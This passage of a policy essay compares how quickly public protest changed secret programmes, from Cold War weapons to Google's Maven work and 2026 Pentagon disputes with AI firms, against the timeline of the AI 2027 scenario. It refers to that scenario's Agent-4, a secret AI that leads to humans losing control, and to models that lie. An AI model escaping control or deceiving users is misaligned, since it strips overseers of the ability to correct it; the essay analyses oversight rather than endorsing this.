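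The employees' protest was pivotal to Google's decision but not to Maven's future. Voters hardly took part. The staff had influence because Google needed engineers whom its rivals were eager to hire. OpenBrain's employees have the same kind of leverage when they save their chief executive.

### The disputes of 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove AI companies' limits on military use. Anthropic's contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from a court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and by 6 March the Pentagon had declared the company's model Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal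 within 180 days.

Hegseth made the two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its "arrogance" (Fortune's *Judge*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

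Google's staff had less success than in 2018. In April a group of them urged the company to refuse all classified work, arguing that it could not enforce its own safeguards on the Pentagon's systems (SpaceWar). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes lobbying senior managers without success before the company quietly signed. In October, Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reported that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, had also resigned over the military contracts.

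Other staff are trying to organise. On 12 November two British unions asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 employees could join if the unions win the ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, wrote in May that the employees' leverage now appeared limited. This is probably partly because the Pentagon has more suppliers. When eight companies offer similar models, the military loses little if employees at one of them revolt. Google did leave a $100 million contest in February to build voice controls for drone swarms. It left after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources.

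### How long did it take?

The table shows how long each programme ran before the public learned what it later objected to, and how long after that something changed. People had known about the biological weapons programme since 1946, but its row counts from the sheep deaths because they started the controversy. The last row is fictional and ends at humans' last chance to keep control, rather than at a change.

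| Programme | Start | Disclosure | Change | Start to disclosure | Disclosure to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1943 | March 1968 | Renunciation, November 1969 | About 25 years | 20 months |
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | Surveillance act, October 1978 | About 30 years | About 3 years |
| Clipper chip | April 1993 | April 1993 | Gore's retreat, July 1994 | None | 15 months |
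| Total Information Awareness | January 2002 | November 2002 | Funding cut, September 2003 | 10 months | 10 months |
| Bulk telephone records | October 2001 | June 2013 | End of collection, November 2015 | Nearly 12 years | 30 months |
| Google's work on Maven | September 2017 | March 2018 | Decision not to renew, June 2018 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Neutron bomb | 1958 | June 1977 | Production deferred, April 1978 | About 19 years | 10 months |
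| Sentinel missile defence | September 1967 | September 1967 | Construction halted, February 1969 | None | 17 months |
| AI 2027: Agent-4 | September 2027 | October 2027 | Last chance, December 2027 | About 1 month | About 2 months |

The median time from disclosure to change in the eight real cases is 16 months. AI 2027 allows about two months, so its events would have to unfold eight times as slowly for a typical response to arrive in time. Google took only three months to decide to stop working on Maven, but its employees brought about the decision, and the company continued the work for another nine months.

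In AI 2027, Agent-4 stays secret for about a month, whereas the shortest secret in the table lasted six. If the memo had taken six months to leak, Americans would have read about Agent-4 in March 2028, probably after humans had lost control. A quick leak is still believable, because real AI incidents have sometimes become public fairly fast, as the Medicare breach did after 97 days.

Frightened governments can also move faster than these figures suggest. Carter and Congress had no deadline, and some of the delay came from hearings, lawsuits and elections that nobody was trying to hurry. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single order. The median is therefore a fair guide to how long it takes to build a campaign and win a vote, but it can greatly overstate how long a frightened president would take to act.

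### The secrets that never came out

Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, and they aren't a random sample, because historians can study only the programmes they know about. Suppose a government runs 100 secret programmes, journalists uncover 20 of them, and protests change eight of those. The public would have changed 40% of the programmes it heard about, but only 8% of the total. The secrets that lasted longest are also the most likely to be missing, so the typical secret probably lasts longer than the table suggests.

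This selection of cases also hides some of the public's influence. Officials may drop a plan because they expect an outcry if it leaks, which leaves no protest for historians to record. Nobody knows how often this happens, but SHAMROCK may be a partial example, since the NSA ended it while investigators were closing in.

Nearly all the cases come from the United States, which has a free press, competitive elections and courts that sometimes rule against the government. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the work continued for years. Soviet citizens had no such means of pressure and could do nothing to stop it. This matters for AI 2027 because in the scenario China, whose citizens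 also lack these means, is only a few months behind OpenBrain.

### What is different about AI?

Private ownership gives people some ways to apply pressure that they didn't have against the NSA. AI companies compete for staff, who can resign, talk to reporters and join a union, and for customers, who can leave. A company can also take the government to court, as Anthropic did, and make much of a dispute public. Congress could end Total Information Awareness with one clause because it funded the programme, but it has no such control over research that investors fund, and freedom-of-information laws don't apply to a private laboratory's files.

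Competition cuts both ways. The Pentagon replaced Google with Palantir, and it turned to other companies when Anthropic refused its terms.

AI also has hundreds of millions of users, whereas hardly anyone knowingly used SHAMROCK. These users can notice when a model lies or behaves strangely, and they could refuse a product, as telephone buyers could refuse Clipper. But many of them rely on AI, which makes a broad ban harder to win. A boycott would also have little effect on a model like Agent-4, which the company doesn't sell.

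The programmes in the table that came closest to ending for good were the ones their owners could do without. The American military had nuclear weapons and didn't need anthrax, and the NSA could manage without its store of telephone records. Agencies still wanted better data mining and drone analysis, so that work survived. OpenBrain's leaders believe Agent-4 keeps them ahead of China, so it is the kind of programme an owner will try to save.

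Data centres are as hard to hide as missile bases, and residents can fight a new one for the same reasons. But they cannot see which AI model is running inside. Anyone driving past Sentinel's abandoned site near Boston could see that the Army had not built the base. If OpenBrain promised to stop using Agent-4, its neighbours could not tell whether it had kept its promise, because the buildings would look the same and draw the same power whichever model was running.
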